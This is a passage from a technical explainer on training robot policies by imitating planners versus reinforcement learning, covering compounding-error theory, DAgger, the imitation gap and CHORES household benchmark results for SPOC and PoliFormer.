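Jang and colleagues started with 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down. They then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as pouring water and opening a microwave. A policy trained only on these videos scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the original recordings. The scores include partial credit, so picking up the bottle earned half the marks for pouring. In another test, adding generated videos to a small number of real recordings raised average success on four humanoid tasks, including folding a towel, from 37% to 46.4%.

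People still had to record the robot, photograph each starting scene and think of the instructions. The method also needs much more computation. One dataset of 240,000 trajectories took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per trajectory. MolmoBot-Engine needs about 14 seconds, though on a different type of processor.

A generated video also has no object coordinates, so a program cannot easily check whether the task succeeded. Jang and colleagues used one video model in most of their robot experiments, and in a separate benchmark GPT-4o judged that 72% of that model's videos of new behaviours followed the instruction. Removing the failures requires a person or another model, and models that judge robot videos still miss many of them.

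### Planner-made and RL-made data compared

*AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write both planners and rewards for the same simulated tasks, so the two approaches can be compared fairly directly. The planner is a Python program that uses human-written commands such as "move to" and "grasp". A vision-language model watches the planner's attempts and suggests corrections. The RL method is a version of Eureka.

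Gong and colleagues counted a task as solved if a method succeeded in more than 10% of attempts. For a smaller set of tasks, they then trained policies to copy the successful trajectories.

| Type of task | Solved by planner | Solved by RL | Success after copying planner | Success after copying RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 81% | 69% | 42.0% | 4.7% |
| Pick and place | 76% | 73% | 40.7% | No result |
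| Pushing | 54% | 60% | 29.3% | 19.8% |
| Stacking | 44% | 33% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Opening drawers | 0% | 17% | No result | 2.6% |

RL solved nearly as many tasks as the planner, but its trajectories were much harder to copy. In the pick-and-place tasks, it had learned to push objects to the target instead of picking them up. Gong and colleagues conclude that RL data are as good or better for tasks with continuous contact. However, the planner's data gave the better result for pushing, and RL was clearly better only for drawers. The best method for opening drawers was a hybrid, in which a planner moves the gripper to the handle and a small RL policy, trained with a sparse reward, takes over. Policies that copied the hybrid's trajectories opened drawers 29.1% of the time.

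Even the result for drawers may be weak evidence about the limits of planning. The planner had no command for opening a drawer, and Gong and colleagues simply added one when they wanted drawer demonstrations for a physical robot. MolmoBot-Engine's planner also opens drawers, using a hand-written script that follows the rail.

### When a planner is cheaper than a reward

A planner also needs a success test, and MolmoBot-Engine's test for a mug in a box could serve as a sparse reward without any changes. The planner replaces the dense reward, but engineers have to write a script for each type of task, code to detect slips and failed grasps, and software to generate grasps for thousands of objects. The price of one or two cents per trajectory excludes this work. The work can be reused, though. The same pick-and-place script handled thousands of different objects, and its variants differ only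 in where the arm puts the object down.

Rewards can also be reused for new objects, so this doesn't settle which method takes less work. The planner's main advantage is that its mistakes are easier to find and do less damage. An engineer can watch a script fail in simulation immediately, but may not notice a bad reward until a policy has trained on it. A planner that succeeds only a quarter of the time is also good enough, because the program discards the failures. The same filter can remove an RL specialist's failures, but less reliably, because RL searches for any behaviour that scores well. For example, the robots that pushed objects instead of picking them up presumably passed their success test.

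Writing a planner therefore probably takes less work when an engineer can work out from the geometry where the robot should go. Such tasks include moving rigid objects, opening doors and drawers, and navigating a house, which SPOC's planners do by following shortest paths. RL is better when the engineer can recognise the right result but can't easily describe the movement. In one of AnyTask's stacking tasks, the robot had to knock over one object before it could put another on top, which the hybrid method learned to do but the planner did not. Trajectory optimisation is a third option for tasks with many changing contacts, if a person can demonstrate roughly what to do.

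Cloth and liquids are still difficult for planners and for RL in simulation, because both methods depend on accurate physics. MolmoBot-Engine leaves out soft objects for this reason. SyVLA instead learned to fold shirts from human demonstrations and practice on a physical robot. Video models may reduce the number of demonstrations such tasks require, but people still have to steer the robot first.

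## Copying an expert: why training is stable and how the robot still fails

Behaviour cloning treats a generator's saved trajectories as an ordinary supervised learning problem, much like labelling photographs. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which presents a VLA for folding cloth items, describes this approach as simple and stable, but notes that a robot may be unable to recover if it strays from its demonstrations.

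### A known answer for every step

When the policy chooses among separate commands, as the mug-fetching robot does, the network gives each of the 20 commands a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the cross-entropy loss, training pushes each command's score up or down by an amount proportional to

$$y_i-p_i,$$

where *p* is the command's current probability and *y* is 1 for the expert's command and 0 for the others. If the expert turned left and the policy gives that turn a probability of 10%, the push on its score is 0.9. Once the probability reaches 99%, the push is only 0.01. RL can lack this brake. When a critic gives an action a negative advantage, the push stays near full strength however improbable the action becomes, as probably happened when the shirt-folding policy SyVLA collapsed.

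Continuous movements need a different loss because there is no list of commands to score. The obvious choice is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements, but it fails when the demonstrations solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them pass 10 cm to the left of a vase and half pass 10 cm to the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error goes straight into the vase. Flow matching avoids this. One training example works as follows:

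1. The program takes a recorded movement *A*, say 2 cm forwards.
2. It draws random noise *z*, say −1 cm, and a mixing proportion *s*, say 0.25.
3. It computes the mixture *sA* + (1 − *s*)*z*, here −0.25 cm.
4. The network receives the mixture, the proportion, the images and the instruction, and predicts *A* − *z*, here 3 cm. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.

At run time, the model starts with noise of −1 cm and adds a quarter of the predicted 3 cm in each of four steps, which gives the recorded 2 cm. In the vase example, some starting noise leads to a path on the left and some to a path on the right.

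With either loss, the correct answer is in the dataset before training begins. Behaviour cloning therefore needs no critic, and its targets stay the same when the policy changes. A 500-step episode supplies 500 targets instead of the single number a sparse reward would give, so each update depends much less on luck. Engineers can also set some trajectories aside and measure the loss on them without running the robot. None of this guarantees the best possible weights, but language-model developers pretrain much larger networks in essentially the same way.

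### How small errors add up

The loss on held-out trajectories covers only situations the expert reached, but on the robot, the policy's own actions determine what the cameras record next. A small mistake can therefore lead to situations the expert never reached, where the policy is more likely to make further mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length.

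Suppose that a copy chooses a wrong command on 0.1% of steps while it is on the expert's path, and that an episode lasts 500 steps. It gets through the whole episode without an error with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so the chance of at least one error is 39%. In the worst case, the first wrong turn takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it never finds its way back. The average number of steps spent off course is then the chance of having already gone wrong, added up over the episode:

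$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2\quad\text{when }\varepsilon T\text{ is small.}$$

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and an episode length *T* of 500, the exact sum is 107, so a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time would spend more than a fifth of the episode off course. Doubling the episode length would more than triple the sum, to 368.

The general bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, is

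$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost of an episode in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the copy and π\* is the expert. In the example, the bound allows up to 250 lost steps. Some tasks produce quadratic growth, so no bound with slower growth holds for all tasks.

Most robots can correct some of their mistakes, though. If the robot took only 10 steps to get back on course after each error, it would lose about 5 steps per episode instead of 107. Halving its error rate without teaching it to recover would only reduce the loss to 58 steps.

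### DAgger and what it asks of the expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects demonstrations of recovery by letting the learner make mistakes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train on all of it, and repeat.

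After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon+O(1).$$

The error rate ε is now the lowest that any single policy could achieve across all the situations the learners themselves reached. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The O(1) term does not grow with the length of the episode. If the expert can undo any mistake in about 10 steps, the middle term is 5 in the 500-step example. But if the robot can knock the mug off the table and break it, one mistake can add cost at every remaining step, and the bound becomes quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that, in the worst case, DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning.

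DAgger requires an expert that can give the right action wherever a half-trained robot ends up, in every round of training. A planner in a simulator can do this easily because it computes a new shortest path from any position. A person would have to specify the right movement for thousands of steps without steering the robot. DeMaVLA uses a human-gated version, in which a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble and the correction becomes new training data.

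Running half-trained policies on physical hardware can also be risky. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that the policies DAgger ran on a simulated humanoid task earned 80% less reward than the expert. A physical humanoid running such policies could fall many times.

### When longer episodes are not harder

The calculation above held the error rate fixed as the episode grew longer. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that the length penalty can disappear if training uses the cross-entropy loss, because longer demonstrations also contain more examples. Suppose the episodes double to 1,000 steps and the number of demonstrations stays the same. A network that applies the same rules at every step now has twice as many examples, so its error rate might fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of at least one error is still 39%. If the maximum reward for an episode is also fixed,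 such as 1 for fetching the mug, the average reward lost to errors does not grow with length.

The result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy and that this policy does not get harder to learn as the task gets longer. A planner that uses the mug's coordinates breaks the first assumption, because no policy can compute the planner's choices from camera images that don't show the mug.

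*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that the theory also depends on matching the expert exactly. A copy can pick exactly the right command out of 20, but it will almost never reproduce a movement of 2.137 cm to the last decimal. If every inexact movement counts as an error, the error rate is 100% and the bounds are useless. Dividing movements into bins makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding errors, which can also grow.

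Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances to the system quickly die away by themselves. In the systems they constructed, any method that produces a similarly smooth, deterministic copy can end up with an error at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131.

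A simplified version of their argument shows where the growth comes from. Suppose that a robot has a sideways offset *x*, which the expert always keeps at zero, and that the offset changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=\pm1.05\,x_t+u_t,$$

where *u* is the robot's correction. The sign is a fixed property of the robot, but the demonstrations don't reveal it because *x* is zero in all of them. For small offsets, a smooth copy's correction is roughly *k* times the offset. Each step then multiplies the offset by either *k* + 1.05 or *k* − 1.05, depending on the sign, and no value of *k* makes both smaller than 1.05 in size. For one of the two signs, an initial error of 1 mm therefore grows to at least 13 cm after 100 steps. This toy robot is unstable without corrections. The full proof needs more dimensions to get the same effect in a stable system.

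The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's trajectories, including RL on stored data. But Simchowitz and colleagues built these systems to be difficult, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often ordinary robots have the problem. When they trained a policy on one such system, its held-out loss fell while its error in operation rose. An engineer who used the loss to choose when to stop training would have picked one of the worst versions. Even random movements did better than all the policies they trained, because the random errors died away.

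### The imitation gap: a mug in one of two rooms

A perfect copy can also fail if the expert uses information the robot does not have. Suppose a hallway has a room on each side, and the mug is equally likely to be in either. The planner has the mug's coordinates and always drives directly to the correct room, but the robot's cameras show the same hallway in both cases. The next action leads left in half of the training examples and right in the other half, so the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the policy gives each direction a probability of 50%.

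The trained robot therefore picks a room at random and is wrong half the time. It then stands in a room without a mug, and no demonstration shows a robot going into such a room and coming out again. Recording more trajectories of the same kind doesn't help.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, state this as a theorem. For an observation *o*, the policy that minimises the cross-entropy loss is

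$$\pi(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{*}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big],$$

where *S* is the full situation, including the mug's position, and *f* keeps only what the robot can observe. The policy's probabilities are the average of the expert's over all the situations that look the same to the robot, weighted by how often they occur in training. The theorem requires a network flexible enough to represent any rule based on the robot's observations, and training that minimises the expected loss exactly.

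Following this average is often a poor way to search. If the mug is in the left room 70% of the time, the copy goes left 70% of the time and chooses correctly in 58% of episodes (0.7² + 0.3²). A robot that always tried the left room first would choose correctly in 70% of episodes, and a robot that could turn back would find the mug every time.

Copying an expert can also give a worse result than doing nothing. Weihs and colleagues describe a game in which an agent chooses one of several doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a penalty of 2. An expert that has been told the answer always opens the door with the reward of 2. With four doors, its copy, without that information, picks one of the last three at random and loses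 0.67 on average. RL could then have great difficulty improving the copy, because it would first have to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance.

DAgger would solve only part of the two-room problem. When the robot entered the empty room, the planner would direct it back out, so the robot could learn to turn round. In the hallway, the planner would still direct it left half the time and right half the time. The planner would also never demonstrate a detour to look through a window, because it already has the mug's coordinates.

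Weihs and colleagues give a related example of a robot in a corridor with the goal at one end. If the training data cover the whole corridor and not just the expert's paths, the robot copying the expert chooses left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the robot can see only one step away, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end, whereas a robot that kept going in one direction would take 9.

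Real training never meets the theorem's conditions exactly, and a real house has more clues than an empty hallway. Ehsani and colleagues observed, for example, that SPOC learned to explore and backtrack even though it was trained only on shortest paths.

### Noise and recorded recoveries

A generator can teach recovery with less work than DAgger by disturbing the expert. Laskey and colleagues add noise to the expert's movements during each demonstration, so the dataset includes the expert's corrections. They set the amount of noise to approximate the trained policy's errors. On a physical robot that grasped objects in clutter, with human experts, this improved average performance by 62% over behaviour cloning. In the humanoid simulation, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%.

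In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) recommend adding noise to the expert's actions when the robot executes them, but recording the original actions as training data. In their tests on a simulated running robot, recording the noisy actions was catastrophic at a noise level that improved performance when the original actions were recorded. They also recommend collecting some trajectories without noise, because the noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path.

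When training uses an equal mix of clean and noisy trajectories, the error in operation is provably at most the training error times a factor proportional to the episode's length. This holds even if the robot would be unstable without the expert's corrections. In experiments, the method did about as well as DAgger without ever running a half-trained policy. However, the proof assumes smooth physics, and forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a mug.

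With small amounts of noise, the robot learns to correct a slightly misplaced gripper, but not to pick up a dropped mug. To recover from larger mistakes, it needs recorded examples of recovery, so MolmoBot-Engine also restarts its script after a failed grasp. *PGDG* (2026) generates recoveries around existing demonstrations and uses a physics simulation to check that they work. Neither noise nor retries help the robot choose which room to search, because the planner still has the mug's coordinates and never has to look for it.

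### Varied scenes

Adding new houses, objects and starting positions to the training data makes the first mistake less likely, since the robot more often meets something similar to what it was trained on. Variation can also limit how errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its path at every step and the expert corrects disturbances. Achieving that spread requires varying the robot's own positions and movements, not just surroundings such as the wallpaper.

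Varied starting positions may also help a little with the imitation gap. If some episodes start in a room without the mug, the planner shows how to leave that room. The robot may then leave a wrong room it has entered, particularly if its policy has only a short memory and the two situations look alike.

### Action chunks and longer memory

Most VLAs predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them before using new camera images. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can prevent compounding error. If disturbances die away by themselves and the robot executes long enough chunks, the error in operation stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the episode lasts. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action gives no such protection. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds them to the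 commanded position. The simulated running robot does not meet it, and chunking made its performance much worse.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunks help mainly by making up for the policy's limited memory. A person may pause for a second before inserting a part, but a policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long the pause has lasted, so it may never move again. A long chunk carries the robot through the pause. This is a kind of imitation gap, in which the missing information is the expert's memory.

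A test of this idea used a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. One scripted expert acted only on what the policy could see, and the other had hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies that copied the first expert did best when they used new images after every action, while policies that copied the second did better with longer chunks of actions. Three rounds of human-gated DAgger fixed missed insertions but did not stop copies of the second expert from endlessly realigning the leg.

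The two explanations are compatible. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, even copies of the first expert did best with four-action chunks, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues found large benefits from chunking with 50 to 100 trajectories. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with 200 or more demonstrations, the expert's hidden memory mattered much more.

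A policy given more past images no longer needs long chunks to get through a pause. With 16 or 20 past images, the policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second scripted expert, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, versus 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. The gain is small, but using new images more often also lets the robot react if something moves. Longer memory would help the mug-fetching robot remember which room it had searched, but would not help it choose where to look first.

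A planner that computes every action from the current situation has no hidden pauses, so the data it generates can avoid this problem. But discarding failed attempts might bring some of the problem back. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this filtering makes the remaining actions depend on information the policy cannot see. If so, a planner that fails three-quarters of the time may be harder to copy than it appears from its successful trajectories.

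### An expert with less information

The most direct remedy for the imitation gap is to restrict the planner to information the robot could have. The planner could visit one room after another until the mug came into view, instead of driving straight to it. Weihs and colleagues found in a small grid world that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. But the trajectories become longer, and an engineer has to program a sensible search, which is harder than computing a shortest path.

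Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, keeps the fully informed expert but copies it selectively. Alongside the robot's policy, ADVISOR trains a second policy to predict the expert's actions from the robot's observations alone. The robot mostly imitates the expert where these predictions are accurate, as when the mug is in view, and learns mostly by RL where they aren't, as in the hallway. Somebody therefore still has to supply a reward.

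## Imitation against reinforcement learning on one household benchmark

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained household robots first by imitating planners and then by RL. The comparison is unusually direct because both methods used the same simulator, robot and tests. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small by current standards and none was a VLA.

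### The four CHORES tasks

The benchmark, CHORES, has four tasks. They differ a lot in length, even for a planner that knows where everything is.

| Task | Example | Planner's average length | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | "find a mug" | about 50 steps | 200 |
| Pick up an object in view | "pick up a mug" | about 45 steps | 171 |
| Fetch | "locate a mug and pick up that mug" | about 105 steps | 172 |
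| Visit every room | Tour a five-room house and signal each new room | about 210 steps | 200 |

The robot has 600 steps for each task, or 1,000 for visiting every room. It succeeds at finding an object if it stops within 2 metres of the object, with the object in view, and declares that it has finished. The results below are for CHORES-S, which has 15 types of object (a larger version has 863), in houses that were not in the training data.

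Unlike the success rate, episode-length weighted success (SEL) gives less credit for slower successes. A failure scores 0, and a success scores the number of steps the planner needs divided by the number the robot takes, up to a maximum of 1. SEL is the average score over all test episodes, as a percentage. For example, a robot that finds the mug in 100 steps when the planner needs 50 scores 0.5 for that episode.

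### SPOC: copying shortest paths

To generate SPOC's training data, Ehsani and colleagues wrote planners that followed shortest paths through the simulated houses. The robot moves only in fixed steps, so it follows each path approximately, and the planner computes a new path if the robot gets stuck. For a grasp, the planner raises the arm to the object's height, turns the gripper out of the way, extends the arm, turns the gripper back over the object, then lowers and closes the gripper. In 20% of cases it repeats part of the grasp at random, so the recordings include small corrections. If any other stage fails, the program discards the trajectory.

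SPOC consists of two small transformers on top of pretrained encoders. The first combines the two camera images and the instruction into one summary per step. The second uses the summaries and actions so far to choose the next command. During training it received at most 100 consecutive steps at a time, but on the robot it received the whole episode. To prepare it for longer episodes, Ehsani and colleagues shifted the step numbers in each training example by a random amount, up to 900.

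The RL baseline was a recurrent network trained with extensively shaped rewards, with a separate policy for each task. It used the same pretrained image encoder as SPOC. The table gives success rates for both and for two other versions of SPOC. One learned all four tasks together, and the other also received a box from the simulator marking the target object in each image.

| Task | RL, shaped rewards | SPOC, one task each | SPOC, all four tasks | SPOC, all four tasks, with boxes |
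|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 36.5% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up | 71.9% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Fetch | 0.0% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 47.3% |
| Visit every room | 16.5% | 43.7% | 40.5% | 36.7% |
| Average | 31.2% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 65.0% |

Imitation outperformed reinforcement learning on every task, by an average of 19 percentage points. The paper's introduction puts the advantage at close to 30 points, but the largest gap in its results is 27, on the task of visiting every room.

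On Fetch, Ehsani and colleagues' RL policy never succeeded, despite what they describe as extensive efforts. It still entered about half of the rooms, much like SPOC.

### Frames per second and hours of training

SPOC trained at about 3,500 frames per second and RL at about 175, which is a large practical advantage for SPOC. Imitation can reuse stored images from disk, whereas RL has to simulate every new step. For object finding, SPOC was trained on about 99,000 episodes containing 5 million frames, and it went through each episode roughly 45 times. The RL policies each trained for about 40 million steps. SPOC therefore got a better result from about an eighth as much distinct experience.

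The speed of 3,500 frames per second also leaves out the time needed to generate the trajectories, which was probably short. Even at the speed of the RL runs, simulating 5 million frames would take only about eight hours on one machine, although discarded attempts would add to that.

Ehsani and colleagues trained SPOC for two days and the RL policies for four, each on eight GPUs, for a total of 384 GPU-hours for imitation and 768 for RL. The paper describes the hardware as the same, but its appendix lists A100s for SPOC and A6000s for RL. A6000s are generally slower for this kind of work, so RL used twice the GPU-hours but less than twice the computation.

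### Why shortest paths worked this time

In earlier work on another simulated object-finding benchmark, policies trained to copy shortest paths succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with about 35% for policies that copied people. Ehsani and colleagues tested several possible reasons for SPOC's better results, starting with the amount and variety of data.

| Training data for object finding | Success |
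|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes | 19.0% |
| 10,000 episodes | 39.0% |
| 100,000 episodes from 10,000 houses | 57.0% |
| 100,000 episodes from 100 houses | 43.5% |

Each tenfold increase in episodes added about 20 points. Spreading the same number of episodes over more houses added 13.5 points. The full collection has about 200,000 houses, but the training data for each task came from only 8,000 to 13,000 of them, so the experiments do not show how much using the rest would help.

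Ehsani and colleagues suggest that too few houses may explain the earlier failures, since one previous study used 120 scenes. This can only be part of the explanation, because SPOC still succeeded 43.5% of the time with 100 houses. The benchmarks also differ, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

The choice of image encoder made at least as much difference as the choice between imitation and RL. SPOC's average over the four tasks fell from 49.9% to 26.6% when it used an older encoder, a version of CLIP. The RL policies averaged 31.2% with the newer encoder.

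Training with a shorter memory also lowered average success, to 39.9% when the window was cut from 100 steps to 50 and to 27.8% when it was cut to 10. With the shortest window, success on Fetch fell to 2.3%, as one might expect for a task that involves a long search. But success at picking up an object in view also fell, from 90.1% to 56.7%. One reason may be that only the training window changed. On the robot, each version still received the whole episode, so the version trained on 10 steps had to process histories many times longer than any it was trained on.

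The last test replaced the shortest-path planner with one that explored. This planner went from room to room, approaching unseen objects until it had seen at least 75% of the room's objects or the target came into view. Imitating it gave 46.5% success, compared with 57.0% for imitating shortest paths, and SEL fell from 46.2 to 27.9.

This is weak evidence against the idea that an expert should have to search as the robot does, because the exploring planner relied on even more privileged information than the original. It knew where the unseen objects were and headed for them, so the robot could not tell from its cameras why the planner chose one direction over another. A planner restricted to what the robot could see would be a better test of the imitation gap.

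### PoliFormer: RL with a much larger budget

In *PoliFormer*, a paper from the same institute, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used RL to train a network much like SPOC's from scratch. The network found the object in 85.5% of the CHORES-S test episodes.

Most of PoliFormer's changes were meant to speed up reinforcement learning. A transformer would normally reprocess the whole episode so far at each step. PoliFormer stores the intermediate results for earlier steps in a KV-cache, so it only has to process the new step and relate it to the earlier ones. The computation per step then grows in proportion to the length of the episode instead of its square.

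Zeng and colleagues trained with 192 simulated robots running in parallel on 32 graphics processors. They increased the batch size as training went on instead of lowering the learning rate. Each robot contributed 32 steps per update at first, then 64, and finally 128, for a final batch of 24,576 steps.

They also simplified the simulator. Computing the robot's continuous motion was slow, so the program instead checked whether the path was clear and, if it was, moved the robot directly to its new position. This change and faster object loading raised the simulator's speed from about 550 steps per second to 950.

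The reward had three parts:

- 10 for finding the object;
- a penalty of 0.01 for every step;
- a reward for getting closer to the object than at any earlier point in the episode, equal to the reduction in straight-line distance.

The third part avoids the rocking problem because a robot that backs away and returns gets no reward for covering the same ground again. It also does not penalize moving away from the target, so a robot that detours around a wall receives only the small penalty for each step.

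Zeng and colleagues took this reward from earlier work on navigation and used an existing implementation, so most of the reward engineering for this task was already done. But they warn that RL on long tasks needs careful reward shaping, and that new tasks such as handling objects would need new rewards.

A version of PoliFormer trained with the same reward received the target as a box in the camera image instead of a name. It found the object 92.0% of the time when the simulator supplied perfect boxes. With an object detector drawing the boxes, the same policy can look for a bicycle or follow a person without further training.

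Training took 4.5 days on the 32 GPUs, or 3,456 GPU-hours, which is nine times as many as for SPOC and 4.5 times as many as for the earlier RL policies.

| | SPOC | Earlier RL policy | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience for object finding | 5 million stored frames | about 40 million steps | at least 300 million steps |
| Processors | 8 A100s, 2 days | 8 A6000s, 4 days | 32 A6000s, 4.5 days |
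| GPU-hours | 384 | 768 | 3,456 |
| Success at finding an object | 57.0% | 36.5% | 85.5% |

Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier RL policy did badly partly because its training was too short. Their experiments with another robot, LoCoBot, support this. After 435 million training steps, a recurrent network with an older image encoder found the object in 67.7% of tests. Replacing a three-layer recurrent memory with a three-layer transformer added an average of 5.5 points over two sets of tests. LoCoBot's tests differ from CHORES, so 67.7% is not directly comparable with 36.5%, but longer training probably accounts for much of the improvement between the two RL results.

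The score of 85.5% was slightly lucky: when Zeng and colleagues repeated the test 16 times, the policy averaged 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Its score varies between runs because the robot samples its actions at random and the test program randomly alters the images. Two years later, Yong and colleagues reached 87.6% by adding RL to an imitation policy, but that score is not clearly better on a test of 200 episodes.

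### What more demonstrations could and could not do

Because RL used nine times as much computation, imitation should perhaps get more data. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a version of SPOC on 2.3 million planner trajectories instead of 100,000. It scored 60.0%, up from 57.0%, but averaged 56.7% when they repeated the test 16 times, so 23 times as much data made no clear difference on this test.

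The extra data did help in parts of a larger test. Zeng and colleagues grouped new episodes by the length of the planner's path to the object, with 2,000 in each group.

| Planner's path | SPOC, 100,000 trajectories | SPOC, 2.3 million | PoliFormer | SPOC with boxes | PoliFormer with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 m | 62.9% | 69.7% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Over 3 m | 48.2% | 53.5% | 82.6% | 78.7% | 90.4% |
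| Over 10 m | 34.1% | 31.0% | 72.3% | 70.6% | 86.0% |

The extra trajectories raised success by about 7 points when the object was near, but lowered it by 3 points when the object was more than 10 metres away. This pattern fits the imitation gap, because more shortest paths can teach the robot to recognise a mug and drive up to it, but not where to look next. Zeng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that expert trajectories contain few recoveries from mistakes, and the robot has more chances to make mistakes on a long route.

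These results also qualify Ehsani and colleagues' conclusion that most of SPOC's failures came from poor recognition rather than poor exploration. They based it on SPOC's success at finding objects, which rose to 85.0% with perfect boxes. Recognition does seem to be the larger problem, because boxes added 27 to 37 points in every group. But even with boxes, SPOC's success fell by 20 points between the shortest and longest paths, compared with 12 for PoliFormer, so RL apparently also taught the robot to search better.

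After visiting more than four rooms, PoliFormer began to lose track of where it had been and sometimes searched the same room again.

Imitation could also improve without more planner trajectories. In *P3Nav*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy built around a large language model, using the roughly 99,000 object-finding trajectories from CHORES-S. The policy's memory skips images taken close to a position it has already stored, so 60 images can cover a long search. The policy succeeded 65.7% of the time.

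They then had GPT-4o write a description of the surroundings for each trajectory, a route, and the common-sense reasons for the route, such as looking for a laptop on a desk. Training on these texts alongside the actions raised success to 75.0%. The policy entered 69% of the rooms, compared with 52% for SPOC. But it took longer routes, and its SEL was 34.3, compared with 46.2 for SPOC.

Imitation from shortest paths can therefore exceed SPOC's plateau near 60%. The comparison slightly favours the newer policy, which receives the robot's position as well as images, while SPOC receives only images. PoliFormer had already reached 85.5% the year before Zhong and colleagues described 75.0% as a new state of the art.

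### What a dense reward added

In the paper on FLaRe, the method for fine-tuning SPOC by RL, Hu and colleagues also trained PoliFormer from scratch on more tasks, with both sparse rewards and dense rewards written by hand for each task. In the table below, the imitation results for the first four tasks come from the SPOC policy trained on all four together. The results for the last three come from the SPOC network trained with extra demonstrations for those tasks.

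| Task | RL, sparse reward | RL, dense reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 14.5% | 85.5% | 55.0% |
| Pick up | 0.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Fetch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Visit every room | 12.5% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Find an object by comparison, such as the largest apple | 6.7% | 36.1% | 54.5% |
| Go to a type of room | 57.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Find an object by its use | 35.5% | 53.8% | 62.4% |

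The dense reward gave much better results than the sparse one on five of the seven tasks and made no difference on the other two. On picking up an object, it raised the success rate from 0% to 90.1%. An untrained robot may well stop near a chair by chance and signal that it has finished, but it is very unlikely to bring its gripper within 6 cm of a mug and then choose the pick-up command.

Some of the 71-point gap came from longer training rather than from the reward, however. With the sparse reward, Hu and colleagues stopped after 60 million steps on object finding and 100 million on picking up. With the dense reward, they continued until the policy stopped improving, which took 300 million steps on object finding. A longer run with the sparse reward might have done better than 14.5%.

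The two policies probably have identical scores for visiting every room because both succeed only in one-room houses. The test houses have between one and eight rooms, and Ehsani and colleagues balanced the test by number of rooms. If each size is equally common, one-room houses make up 12.5% of the test, which matches both scores. Both policies may have learned to report the room they started in and stop. If so, the dense reward did not teach the robot to tour a house.

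RL's failure on Fetch is more puzzling. With dense rewards, RL could teach one robot to find an object and another to pick one up, but it could not teach a single robot to do both in sequence. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the reward, the exploration or the length of training was at fault.

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers need significant effort to design a dense reward for each new task that does not lead to collapse. They don't report how many hours this takes, but the two failures give the claim some support, since experts had written the rewards for both tasks. Object finding is the easiest case for reward engineering because distance to the target is a natural measure of progress. A tour of the house has no single target, and a fetching task needs a reward that still works when the robot switches from driving to grasping.

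PoliFormer's lead over imitation is also limited to finding objects. With dense rewards, PoliFormer roughly matched imitation on picking up objects and going to a type of room, and did worse on the other four tasks.

### Architecture, budget and number of tasks

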